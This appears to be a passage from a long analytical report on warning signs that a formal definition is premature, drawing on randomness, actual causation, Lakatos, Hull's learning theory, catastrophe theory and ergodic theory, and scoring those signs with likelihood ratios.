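In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises tried to define a random sequence, such as an endless series of coin tosses. In a "collective", as he called it, the proportion of heads must approach a limit, and it must approach the same limit among any infinite set of tosses that a gambler selects by a rule. The rule may use the results of earlier tosses to decide whether to select the next one, but not the next one's result. So a gambler can't improve the odds by, for example, betting only after three tails in a row.

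Von Mises didn't say exactly what counts as a rule for selecting tosses. If any mathematical function counts, no sequence with a limit of 1/2 qualifies as random, because for every such sequence some function selects exactly the tosses that land heads, even though no gambler could know that function in advance.

Abraham Wald repaired this in 1937 by proving that collectives exist for any countable list of rules, meaning one whose rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For fair tosses, each rule disqualifies a set of sequences with total probability 0, and countably many such sets together still have probability 0. In 1940 Church proposed a particular list, the rules computable in Turing's sense. This was a natural choice because a gambler can only use a rule they are able to follow.

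But in 1939 Jean Ville had already proved that no countable list is enough. For any such list, there is a sequence that meets both of von Mises's conditions, with a limit of 1/2, even though heads never fall behind tails. Such a sequence doesn't look random, because the probability that heads never fall behind with a fair coin is about 8% over 100 tosses and 0.08% over a million, and it approaches 0 as the number of tosses grows.

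A gambler can even get rich from Ville's sequence if the list contains all the computable rules. Let Sₙ be the number of heads minus the number of tails after n tosses. A gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets 1 euro on heads every time has 1 + Sₙ euros, and never goes broke because Sₙ is never negative. Their wealth also grows without limit. If it didn't, Sₙ would keep returning to some value m and eventually never go below it. From then on, heads would follow every return to m, so the rule "select the next toss whenever Sₙ = m" would eventually select only heads. That rule is computable, so the sequence would not be a collective.

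Von Mises wanted his definition to exclude successful gambling systems, but it doesn't, because its conditions concern only proportions. In Ville's sequence, the gambler's total profit grows forever even though the profit per toss approaches 0.

Per Martin-Löf replaced the approach in 1966. His idea was that a random sequence has no exceptional property that an algorithm could detect. A test consists of sets of sequences U₁, U₂, U₃, … such that

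$$\Pr(U_n)\le 2^{-n}$$

and a single algorithm can list the finite beginnings that put a sequence in each set. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₙ, and it is random if it fails no test. To catch Ville's sequence, let Uₙ contain the sequences in which heads don't fall behind during the first N tosses, with N large enough to make the probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10, this takes about 670,000 tosses.

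Martin-Löf's definition covers every property of probability 0 that such a test can detect, not just this one, and he proved that a single universal test detects them all. The definition also keeps von Mises's original idea as a theorem, because every sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense is a collective for Church's rules.

In the 1970s, Claus-Peter Schnorr, Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin found equivalent definitions based on other ideas. One uses Kolmogorov complexity, for programs that mark their own end. A sequence x₁x₂x₃… is random if and only if there is a constant c such that

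$$K(x_1\ldots x_n)\ge n-c\quad\text{for every }n$$

so no program can describe a beginning of the sequence much more briefly than by listing it. Changing the universal machine changes only c. Another definition uses betting strategies with variable stakes. A sequence is random if no strategy makes a gambler's wealth grow without limit, provided that an algorithm can approximate the wealth from below.

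Schnorr himself objected that a gambler can't use a strategy that an algorithm only approximates. He proposed definitions with fully computable bets or tests, which count more sequences as random. Other logicians study stricter definitions. Martin-Löf's definition is the usual standard, but logicians agree on it less than they did on computability, where the rival definitions all turned out to be equivalent.

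### Guns, votes and antidotes

Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation has had three main versions, and its results can depend on the choice of variables. All three extend the lawyers' test that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Suzy's throw fails this test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so the versions hold certain other variables fixed. They differ in which values those variables may take.

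The 2001 version in *Causes and Explanations* allows variables to be fixed at values they did not actually have. For instance, if we imagine that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy does. A second condition excludes Billy's throw as a cause by requiring the effect to follow from the cause in the imagined situation even if some of the remaining variables return to their actual values.

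Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes the counterexample that led to the next version. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun:

$$D=(A\land B)\lor C$$

A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. A clearly didn't cause the death. But the 2001 version counts A's loading of the gun as a cause, because if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded the gun.

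In 2005 Halpern and Pearl strengthened the second condition by requiring the effect to follow even if we make only some of the imagined changes. If we change only C's action, B still doesn't shoot, and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. So A's action no longer counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl claimed that their definition "yields a plausible and elegant account of causation".

More counterexamples followed. In one, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 version, each of A's 17 voters is a cause of the victory and B's voters are not. But if there was also a candidate C, who got no votes, B's two voters become causes too. This is because if eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would have had nine votes, B two and C eight, and one of B's voters also switching to C would have made A and C tie.

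Halpern's 2015 version allows people to fix variables only at their actual values. An event X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if both occurred and there are a different value x′ and a set of variables W, with actual values w*, such that

$$[X\leftarrow x',\;W\leftarrow w^{*}]\;\neg\varphi$$

This means that φ would not have occurred if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values. For joint causes, Halpern also requires that no smaller part of the cause meets this condition. In the shooting, C fires in every situation the definition lets us consider, so A's action makes no difference. In the election, B's voters are no longer causes.

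Halpern calls this version significantly simpler. The second condition disappears, because it holds automatically when the definition uses only actual values. Checking whether a single event is a cause also has lower computational complexity. He supports the change by pointing to how people explain why Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. They say that her rock actually hit it and his did not.

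Unlike the 2005 clause, the 2015 version does well on all three questions. The 2005 clause made the definition longer, and Halpern and Pearl justified it mainly by the examples it handled. However, the successes of the 2015 version are weaker evidence than they look, because Halpern already knew most of the cases. The idea of using only actual values wasn't new either. He and Pearl had considered it in *Causes and Explanations*, but decided that some genuine causes show up only under broader changes.

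One such case is a forest fire started by an arsonist's match and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Under the 2015 version, the two together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself. Halpern later suggested treating each part of a joint cause as a cause, which gives the usual verdict about the fire. But suppose an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Halpern counts it as a success that the antidote alone is not a cause of the victim's survival. The antidote and the absence of poison are a joint cause, however, so his later suggestion makes the antidote a cause again.

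### Twelve definitions and several more

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Sander Beckers objected to repairing definitions by examples alone, because there are "too many examples and even more intuitions". He returned to the older idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. For example, a match, dry wood and oxygen are enough for a fire, but the wood and oxygen alone are not.

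Beckers found six ways to make "sufficient" exact and two for "necessary", which gave him twelve definitions. Nothing could satisfy one of them, and several others were equivalent, so only six were left. One of the six is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, but none of the twelve is equivalent to the 2001 or 2005 version. This supports the 2015 version in a way that examples can't, because Beckers derived an equivalent definition from an idea that people had before they knew the examples.

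Even so, he preferred another of the twelve. Beckers's preferred definition and the 2015 version disagree about a case in which a gang leader shoots someone and his obedient followers shoot at the same moment. Each shot is enough to kill, but the followers would not have shot if the leader had not. The 2015 version counts only the leader's shot as a cause, while Beckers's preferred definition also counts the followers' shots. He admits that his preferred definition looks even more complicated than the 2005 version when stated formally.

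Researchers have continued in several directions since then:

- In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers proposed a new definition based on what the concept of cause does for people who are communicating and learning causal models. Its verdicts are almost identical to those of an earlier definition of his.
- Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, extracted the main features of the Halpern–Pearl definition so that people can apply it to any model that defines counterfactuals.
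- Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, required every intermediate step between a cause and its effect to be a cause as well.

Lee and Bareinboim wanted to solve a problem about switches. A switch S sends current through one of two circuits, and a light comes on if either circuit is active:

$$C_1=S,\qquad C_2=\neg S,\qquad Y=C_1\lor C_2$$

The light comes on whichever way the switch is set, so most people would say that the position of the switch didn't cause it. The 2015 version counts the position as a cause, because if S = 1, we can hold C₂ at its actual value of 0 and change S to 0, and the light stays off. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens gets the switch right but doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle breaking. Lee and Bareinboim claim that theirs is the first definition in the standard framework to get both right.

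They acknowledge a limit to their solution. If a model leaves out the variables that record whose rock hit the bottle, its equations can have the same form as those for a switch, and Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause. They also count it as a switch when Billy holds back because he sees Suzy throw, though many people would say that she broke the bottle in that case too.

According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), researchers are still proposing definitions and finding counterexamples to them. Meanwhile, people use the definitions they have. For example, *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on Halpern's 2015 definition to explain outcomes such as a refused loan.

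### What an observer could have learned from the repairs

Counting the main repairs would not have distinguished these three histories, because each contains two. Privacy researchers added l-diversity and t-closeness to k-anonymity, Wald and Church each restricted von Mises's rules, and Halpern and Pearl's definition changed in 2005 and 2015. K-anonymity and von Mises's definition each gave way to a different idea, while the dispute about causation is still open.

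It would also have come too late for privacy. Differential privacy appeared in the same year as l-diversity and a year before t-closeness, so researchers were already trying a different approach before the patches had accumulated.

Counting definitions is also unreliable because new definitions are not always different from earlier ones. The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed seven definitions of causation in seven papers between 2020 and 2025. Beckers (2026) proved in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* that the seventh is equivalent to the fifth. The fifth differs from the sixth in only one condition. Andreas and Günther had presented the seventh as a different type of account from the fifth and sixth.

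The kind of repair tells us more, though not always about the right thing. The answers below are rough judgements:

| Repair | Explains the old failure | Settles other cases | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-diversity | yes | few | no |
| t-closeness | yes | some | no |
| Wald's countable lists | yes | few | no |
| Church's computable rules | yes | few | no |
| Causation, 2005 | hardly | few | no |
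| Causation, 2015 | yes | many | yes |

Five of the six repairs have a real explanation behind them, including all four that failed to save a definition. Church, for example, used computability to specify which rules a gambler can follow. It was an excellent choice, and Martin-Löf kept it, but in a definition that no longer relied on selecting tosses. So a clause can be principled even though the definition it belongs to is premature. Zermelo's restriction shows that a clause can also be ad hoc when the definition is not premature.

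An observer would have learned more by asking how many repairs a counterexample rules out. The group of four hepatitis patients rules out only definitions that ignore the diagnoses. Ville's theorem rules out every countable list of rules, so anyone could have known from 1939 that a better list would not help. The two-hospital example is less conclusive because it doesn't prove that every condition on a single table must fail. But it shows that a publisher who wants to limit what several tables reveal needs more than a rule about the mix of diagnoses in each.

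Nobody has proved anything about causation as general as Ville's theorem. The nearest result is the one about switches. If a switch and a throw can have the same equations, no definition based only on the equations can reject one and accept the other. Andreas and Günther ran into the same difficulty. Beckers points out that their earlier definitions separated the two cases by structure, while their later ones relied on which events are abnormal. Lee and Bareinboim think the solution is to add detail to the model. If they are right, the definition needs no further clause for these cases, but its users must know which details matter before they ask what caused what.

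## Asking whether the formalism still guides research

Some results about causation help people to decide what caused what. Others concern only the definitions, such as Beckers's proof that Andreas and Günther's seventh definition is equivalent to their fifth. The last warning sign is that work on a definition continues, but nearly all its results answer questions about the definition and no longer about the target. A reader can look for this sign as follows:

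1. Collect the results that people have published about the definition over the last few years.
2. Try to state each one so that someone who cares about the target, but has never learned the definition, would understand it.
3. Ask whether that person would have wanted to know it.

The result that no effective method decides provability passes this test easily, because Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for such a method before anyone had defined "effective method". Beckers's equivalence proof does not pass, but a few results about definitions are no cause for concern. The proof that λ-definable functions are the same as general recursive ones was also about definitions, and it was good evidence for both. The warning sign is several years without other kinds of results.

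Questions about the target can also continue because a definition succeeded. Suppes (1968), in *The Desirability of Formalization in Science*, gives the example of probability. Before Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, people were confused about even its most elementary properties. The axioms cleared this up, but they have interpretations that match nobody's idea of probability. For example, when a cake is sliced, the slices' shares of its weight are never negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do. Philosophers could then ask, more clearly than before, what probability involves beyond the axioms.

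### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The main source for this sign is Lakatos's work on scientific theories. Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, collected papers from a debate about how science develops. In his own paper, Lakatos argued that a conflict with observation can't settle a theory's fate, because its defenders can always adjust some other assumption. He proposed to judge a whole series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃, …, in which each one modifies the last to deal with a problem and keeps its successes. The series is

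- theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact that the one before it did not, and
- empirically progressive if some of those predictions also turn out to be true.

Lakatos called a series progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it doesn't. One of his examples of progress was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet. An example of degeneration was the search by René Descartes's followers for hidden machinery behind Newton's gravity. They believed that nature works like a clock, whose parts have to touch. Their explanations predicted nothing new, and Lakatos dismissed them as a linguistic exercise.

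Lakatos later relaxed the requirement that the predicted fact be unknown. He accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact counts if the theory was not designed to explain it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the shift, but under the original rule this would not have counted in its favor.

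A definition predicts nothing by itself, so the distinction has to be adapted somewhat. The closest equivalent to an unexpected fact is a law or theorem about the target that people can state without the definition. Zahar's amendment corresponds to asking whether a patch also works in cases it was not made for.

### Hull's theory of learning

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull published *Principles of Behavior*, which derived theorems about how animals act from sixteen postulates. Its central concept was habit strength, an exact replacement for the informal idea of how well an animal has learned to do something. In simplified form, the theory says

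$$H=M\,(1-10^{-aN}),\qquad E=D\times H$$

Here N is the number of rewarded trials and a is a learning rate. M is the limit of H and depends partly on the size of the reward. D is a drive such as hunger, and E is the animal's tendency to respond. Each rewarded trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between H and M. If the fraction is a tenth, H is 10% of M after one trial, 19% after two and 27.1% after three.

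For a decade, Hull's theory was probably the most influential in experimental psychology. His ally Kenneth Spence counted references in two leading journals from 1941 to 1950 and found that about 40% of the experimental papers cited Hull, including about 70% of those on learning and motivation.

Some experiments did not fit. In 1942 Leo Crespi had reported that when he changed the amount of food at the end of a runway, rats changed their speed within a few trials. Under the 1943 formula the size of the reward affects the habit itself, which should change only gradually. In his last book, which appeared in 1952, Hull therefore took the size of the reward out of H and made it a separate factor K. Leaving out one further factor, the new formula was

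$$E=D\times K\times H$$

The change also helped with an older puzzle. In a 1930 experiment, rats explored a maze for ten days without finding any food, and made many errors. When food appeared on the eleventh day, they almost immediately did as well as rats that had found food there every day. Hull could now say that they had already formed the habit through some slight reward, such as getting out of the maze, and that the food only raised K. The change was sensible, but it addressed experiments that psychologists already knew about.

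Meanwhile, some of the research had turned to measuring the theory's own quantities. Hull measured habit strength in units called "habs", and from 1947 he and three colleagues published papers on how to derive a scale for E from rats' response times. Such a scale was useful to people who wanted to know how animals learn only if the theory was right. In 1954 the psychologist Sigmund Koch argued, in a critique of more than a hundred pages, that Hull had not tied his variables firmly enough to anything observable for the theory to make definite predictions.

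Hull died in 1952 without writing a planned book that would have extended the system to social behaviour. Nobody else took up the project of deriving all behaviour from one set of postulates. Spence and his students kept some of the equations for studying simple conditioning, and other psychologists built smaller mathematical models of particular experiments.

Hull's defenders can reply that he always expected to revise his postulates, and that psychologists could find mistakes in them only because they were stated exactly. Suppes made a similar point about learning theory in general. One school of psychologists explained learning by links between stimuli and responses, and another by the choice of strategies. Once both sides stated their theories precisely, it was possible to prove that the two kinds of model had the same structure for many experiments.

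A stronger reply is that one of Hull's ideas later became very productive. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner kept the rule that each trial closes a fraction of a gap, but measured the gap from the combined strength of all the signals present. If a tone and a light together precede a shock, the tone's strength changes by

$$\Delta V_{\text{tone}}=\theta\,\bigl(\lambda-(V_{\text{tone}}+V_{\text{light}})\bigr)$$

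where λ is the most that the shock can support and θ is the fraction. Suppose that λ = 1 and that a rat has learned about the tone and the light separately, so that each has a strength of 1. If both now come before the same shock, the gap is 1 − 2 = −1. The rat should therefore become less afraid of each signal, even though a shock still follows every time. Experiments in the 1970s confirmed this strange prediction. It is just the kind of success that Lakatos was looking for, but it came twenty years after Hull's death and from a theory with much more modest aims.

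### Catastrophes in dogs, prisons and stock markets

The French mathematician René Thom offered an exact account of sudden change in a book of 1972. He considered systems that settle where some smooth quantity V is lowest, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. If at most four outside factors slowly change the shape of the bowl, its resting place can suddenly disappear, and the system then jumps to another one. Thom argued that, near the point where this happens, the typical cases all have one of seven forms. The best known is the cusp, which has two outside factors, a and b:

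$$V(x)=\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac12ax^2-bx,\qquad\text{with resting points where}\quad x^3-ax-b=0$$

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the cusp to an angry, frightened dog. Roughly, x is the dog's behaviour, from flight to attack, a is high when the dog feels a lot of both rage and fear, and b is rage minus fear. If a = 3 and b slowly rises, the dog keeps backing away until b = 2, when its resting point at x = −1 vanishes and it jumps to x = 2, an attack. If b then falls, the dog keeps attacking until b = −2. When a is below 0, the dog is calmer and its behaviour changes smoothly.

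Zeeman and others soon used the cusp to model prison riots, stock market crashes, anorexia and much else. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* that the models in biology and the social sciences rested on implausible assumptions, and that catastrophe theory had achieved almost nothing in those fields.

The mathematics helps explain why. Thom's result assumes that the system minimizes a smooth quantity, and nobody had shown that a dog or a prison does this. It describes the system only near the jump and after a suitable change of variables, so measurements of rage and fear need not follow the curve above. It also doesn't determine when the jump happens. In Zeeman's model, the dog's state jumps only when its resting point vanishes, but a system that always moves to the lowest point available would jump at b = 0. A modeller had to choose between these rules on other grounds.

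New applications could therefore keep appearing without teaching anyone much about their subjects. Each one showed that a cusp could describe another kind of sudden change, but people already knew that riots and crashes are sudden. By the mid-1980s, few social scientists were still publishing such models.

Zeeman answered that his models were hypotheses for experimenters to test, and other defenders complained that the critics had passed over the successes in physics. The complaint was fair. Thom's assumptions hold for the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool, because light rays follow paths that make the travel time smallest, or at least stationary. In 1979 the physicists Michael Berry, John Nye and Francis Wright calculated the fine pattern of light around one of the seven forms, and their result closely matched what they photographed through a drop of water.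 The economist J. Barkley Rosser Jr. argued in 2007 that economists too had overreacted to the critique and thrown out useful methods along with the bad models.

So the definition failed for one group of targets and succeeded for another. A reader in 1976 could have told the two groups apart by asking which findings from each application did not depend on already accepting the cusp.

### A formula for goal-directedness

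A single researcher can lose sight of a target, just as large followings like Hull's and Zeeman's can. Adam Shimi, who came to AI alignment from theoretical computer science, described in 2021 how this had happened to him while he was trying to clarify goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at a goal.

Shimi described the temptation to formalize too early as emotional. A researcher has an informal argument that seems to explain a lot, until a colleague finds a weak step or disagrees about what the words mean, and nothing solid is left. In mathematics, people can check a solution and keep it. So the researcher quickly writes down a formula, and from then on studies what follows from it. This is a relief, but it makes it easy to forget to check whether the formula fits the concept. Shimi said he had done this in an earlier post on goal-directedness, and had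 even written another post arguing that he didn't need to look at how people would apply the concept. He later decided that this was wrong. Wentworth pointed out the problem with the formula, and their discussion led Shimi to write his post about ad hoc definitions.

Shimi also warned against judging such a formula by a mathematician's standards. Mathematicians like elegant definitions, but an elegant one may leave out an important detail of the target. They also like general definitions, but if the applications only involve ordinary Euclidean space, finding the exact conditions under which a definition works in more abstract spaces is a distraction and a good example of work that concerns only the definition.

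In the discussion of the post, Wentworth recommended starting from particular uses of a concept. He generally doesn't expect to clarify a concept with fewer than three uses. He compared the method to finding a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. The uses should differ as much as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing, since bearings taken from nearly the same spot would add little.

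This advice makes the sign much faster to apply, because a reader can ask about uses as soon as a definition appears. But counting uses is not enough. Catastrophe theory seemed to fit subjects as different as dogs, prisons and stock markets. A use should count only if the definition helped answer a question people already had about the subject.

Shimi's account is one person's recollection of one mistake, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. He also thought his advice could harm people from fields such as philosophy, where formal definitions are rarer, and he encouraged them to build more mathematical models.

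### Neglect is a different matter

In 1844 Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published a general theory of quantities that have directions as well as sizes. It contained much of what students now learn as linear algebra, including spaces with any number of dimensions. One of the results in his theory is that if U and W are two flat spaces through the same point, then

$$\dim U+\dim W=\dim(U+W)+\dim(U\cap W)$$

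where U + W is the smallest flat space that contains both, and U ∩ W is the part they share. Two different planes through a point in ordinary space have 2 + 2 = 3 + 1, so they must share a line. In four dimensions, 2 + 2 = 4 + 0 is also possible, so two planes can meet in a single point.

Hardly anyone read the book. It was long and philosophical, and even mathematicians who respected Grassmann found it hard to read. He published a rewritten version in 1862, which did no better, and he turned increasingly to studying Sanskrit. In 1864 the publisher disposed of about 600 unsold copies of the original as waste paper. Mathematicians began to take up his ideas only in the late 1860s and 1870s. In 1888 Giuseppe Peano used them to define a vector space in nearly the modern way.

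The sign concerns what people get out of a definition when they work with it, and Grassmann, the one person who worked with this one, got a great deal. He had used an early form of his methods to simplify the theory of the tides, and in 1845 he proposed a new law for the force between electric currents. Both were results about the world that physicists could understand without his definitions. A careful reader who finished the book would not have raised a false alarm, although someone who judged the theory by its influence in 1860 would have called it a dead end.

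Lakatos accepted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that a brilliant school of scholars backed by a rich society might push any fantastic programme ahead. So if we compared Grassmann's theory in 1860 with one that fifty professors worked on, it would be fairer to count discoveries relative to the work put into each than to count discoveries alone.

Hempel and Oppenheim's paper on explanation also started slowly. Salmon, who called it epoch-making in hindsight, found that it had rather little influence in its first decade. Richard Braithwaite's 1953 book *Scientific Explanation* did not cite it. Philosophers who wrote about explanation in those years mostly discussed two narrower questions, whether historians need general laws and how to understand explanations by purpose or function.

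The paper then shaped the field for decades, even though its exact definition collapsed in 1961. One reason is that it left philosophers with good questions about the target. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation needs a law, so they had to say how a law differs from a general statement that just happens to be true. Salmon illustrates the difficulty with two statements:

- No sphere of gold has a mass of more than 100,000 kg.
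- No sphere of enriched uranium has a mass of more than 100,000 kg.

A definition can fail and still guide research if its failures show people something they need to understand about its target. Hempel and Oppenheim required a law to be general, apply everywhere and mention no particular object. Two statements have these features: "No sphere of gold is a mile wide" and "No sphere of enriched uranium is a mile wide." Suppose both are true. The uranium statement seems to be a law, because that much enriched uranium would explode before anyone could finish the sphere. The gold statement seems to be an accident, because nobody has bothered to make such a sphere. Salmon found philosophers still working on the distinction between laws and accidents in the 1980s.

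### A definition that found other work

Ergodic theory is harder to judge, because it did turn away from its original target. When physicists measure the pressure of a gas, they get an average over time. When they calculate it, they average over all the states the gas could be in. In the nineteenth century Ludwig Boltzmann assumed that the two averages are equal, but nobody had a good argument for this. In the early 1930s John von Neumann and George Birkhoff found the condition that was needed. A system is ergodic if its possible states can't be divided into two separate parts, each with a probability above 0, such that a system that starts in one part never enters the other. For such a system, Birkhoff's theorem implies that

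$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}f(T^kx)=\int f\,d\mu$$

for almost every starting state x. Here T moves the system forward by one step, f is the quantity to be measured and μ gives the probabilities of the states. The left side is the average over time and the right side is the average over states.

This looked like the answer to Boltzmann's problem, but as Werndl recounts, the theory had less effect on statistical mechanics than people had expected, partly because it was doubtful, and very difficult to prove, that the systems physicists cared about were ergodic. The theorem also describes an average over infinite time, whereas a measurement may take a second, and a gas would need far longer than the age of the universe to pass through a fair sample of its states. Mathematicians went on to develop ergodic theory as a subject with its own problems.

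A physicist who checked for the sign in 1950 would have found it and been right about gases. But ergodic theory had a large effect on probability. Let x be an endless series of coin tosses, let T remove the first toss, and let f be 1 if the first toss is heads and 0 if it is tails. The left side of the equation is then the proportion of heads, and by the theorem this proportion approaches 1/2 with probability 1. The same theorem covers many series in which each result depends on earlier ones, such as a run of wet and dry days. From the 1960s, ergodic theory also became a framework for studying chaos, in which systems that follow exact rules behave unpredictably.

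The sign can therefore show that a definition has stopped helping with one target, but not that the definition is useless. In this case, even purely internal work proved useful. The entropy that Kolmogorov and Sinai developed to tell systems apart became a standard way to measure chaos, which nobody could have counted on before Kolmogorov introduced it in 1958.

### "Why not wait a little longer?"

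Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought cases like these ruined the whole approach. In his contribution to the 1970 volume, he pointed out that a period of degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance. A rule against degenerating programmes therefore has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. But Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had objected that people who reject a theory at its first conflict with observation give up too soon, and the same objection applies to any time limit.

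A research programme judged to be degenerating can later overtake its rival. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement and active help, argued that the attempt to explain differences between groups' average IQ scores by their environments was degenerating in comparison with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that average scores had risen massively from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain the rise, because the later generations were descended from the earlier ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the supposedly degenerate programme into the lead.

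Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. His standards are for judging how a programme has done so far, and they don't require anyone to leave it. A scientist may stick with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its failures, such as a lack of new predictions. Feyerabend answered that a rule that gives no guidance on what to do is hardly different from "anything goes". The encyclopedia compares such a rule to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest them. Lakatos died in 1974 without publishing a developed answer, and according to the encyclopedia the problem is still open.

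Feyerabend is right that no single time limit would work for every case. Five years would have been too short for Grassmann's theory, and fifty would have been far too long for the dog. But people can use a record of past performance without such a limit. When deciding whether to keep repairing an old car, the owner considers the past repair bills along with what they need the car for and whether a better one is available.

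Lakatos also held that scientists drop a framework when it degenerates in the long run and there is a better rival. A poor record is therefore a stronger reason to leave a definition if another one already answers the questions people have about the target. If there is no rival, a poor record is mainly a reason for some researchers to start looking for one.

Someone who adopts a new definition can also limit how long they will work with it. At the start, they can write down three questions about the target that the definition ought to help answer, and decide how many years of their own work the answers would be worth. Feyerabend could still ask why they should stop when those years are up. They could reply that they now have better uses for their time, without claiming that the definition is hopeless.

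## How well the signs separate failures from successes

The histories so far allow a rough estimate of how far to trust each warning sign. They include six definitions that failed and six that succeeded, judged only by whether people replaced them or made them standard. Actual causation belongs to neither group because researchers still disagree about it.

### Coding twelve definitions

The table below is this report's own coding of the twelve cases. "Early" means a sign was visible within ten years of the proposal, "late" means it became visible after that, and "no" means it never became visible. A question mark means a reasonable person could disagree with the entry.

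The signs here omit the refinements from earlier sections. For the signs concerning the argument and the representation, an entry records what a reader could have found in the definition and its defence, even if nobody did. For the other signs, the date is when the relevant work was published. Counterexamples count as a sign if critics had at least two or a method for producing many, and patches count if people tried at least two.

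| Definition | Outcome | Argument fits a rival | Representation dependence | Trivialization | Counterexamples | Patches | Loss of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive recursion (1920s) | failed | early? | no | no | early | early? | no |
| Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation (1948) | failed | early | no | late | late | late | no? |
| Popper's closeness to truth (1963) | failed | no? | no | late | late | no? | no |
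| Ayer's criterion (1936) | failed | early | no | early | early | late | late? |
| Von Mises's collectives (1919) | failed | early | no | late? | late | late | no |
| k-anonymity (1998) | failed | early | early? | no | early | early | no |
| Turing computability (1936) | succeeded | no | early? | no | no | no | no |
| ε–δ continuity (by 1861) | succeeded | early? | no | no | late | no | no |
| Shannon information (1948) | succeeded | no | early | no | late? | no | no |
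| Axiomatic set theory (1908) | succeeded | early | no | no | no | early? | no |
| Martin-Löf randomness (1966) | succeeded | early? | no | no | no | no | no |
| Differential privacy (2006) | succeeded | no? | no | no | no | no | no |

Fourteen of the 72 entries are disputed, and some of them matter a great deal. Set theory gets a "yes" for early patches only if we count Frege's failed repair and Zermelo's restriction as two patches on the same axiom. If we start counting with Zermelo, the entry becomes "no". Primitive recursion was more of a natural guess than a published definition, so it is debatable whether Péter's stronger recursions were patches.

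The entry for k-anonymity under representation is also a judgement call, because a data table can pass or fail depending on which details the publisher treats as identifying, but that choice may not be arbitrary. The idea of drawing a curve without lifting the pen would support a definition of continuity that also requires a slope at most points, though mathematicians had better reasons for the definition they chose.

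### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate is the share of failures that show a sign, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that show it. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless because it appears equally often in both groups.

| Sign | Early hits | Early false alarms | Ratio | Hits ever | False alarms ever | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
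| Argument fits a rival | 83% | 50% | 1.7 | 83% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Representation dependence | 17% | 33% | 0.5 | 17% | 33% | 0.5 |
| Trivialization | 17% | 0% | – | 67% | 0% | – |
| Counterexamples | 50% | 0% | – | 100% | 33% | 3 |
| Patches | 33% | 17% | 2 | 83% | 17% | 5 |
| Loss of guidance | 0% | 0% | – | 17% | 0% | – |

We can't calculate a ratio if no success shows the sign. We can fix this by adding half a case to each count, as *Compbdt*, a program for comparing medical tests, does when it calculates margins of error. The ratio is then 9 for trivialization, if we ignore dates, and 7 for early counterexamples. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, which evaluates tests for a grapevine disease, uses a common rule of thumb: ratios of 2 to 5 make a small difference, 5 to 10 a moderate one, and more than 10 a large one.

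Trivialization flagged no successes, but the only failure it flagged within ten years was Ayer's criterion. Early counterexamples flagged three failures and no successes. The argument check flagged five failures, but also three successes. Its ratio would be 1 if every disputed entry in its column were decided against it, and 6 if every one were decided in its favour.

Representation dependence appears more often among the successes, but that doesn't make it a sign of success. The table leaves out its most convincing cases, counting a theory's errors and AIXI as a theory of intelligence, because nobody has settled whether they will last. The table is no better for judging loss of guidance. Hull's theory of learning, the clearest example, declined slowly, and critics challenged most of the six failures before anyone could have noticed a decline like that.

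### From a ratio to a probability

*Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, gives the rule for using these numbers:

$$\text{odds after seeing the sign}=\text{odds before}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

Half of the definitions in the table failed, so the odds of failure start at 1 to 1. If a definition has collected two patches within ten years, the ratio of 2 for early patches raises its odds of failure to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. A direct count gives the same result, since two of the three definitions in the table with early patches failed.

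If we recode set theory as having no patches, both of the remaining patched definitions failed, and the probability of failure rises to 100%. If we recode primitive recursion instead, one of the remaining two failed, and the probability drops to 50%, where it started. So recoding one disputed entry can make early patches seem to predict failure perfectly or not at all.

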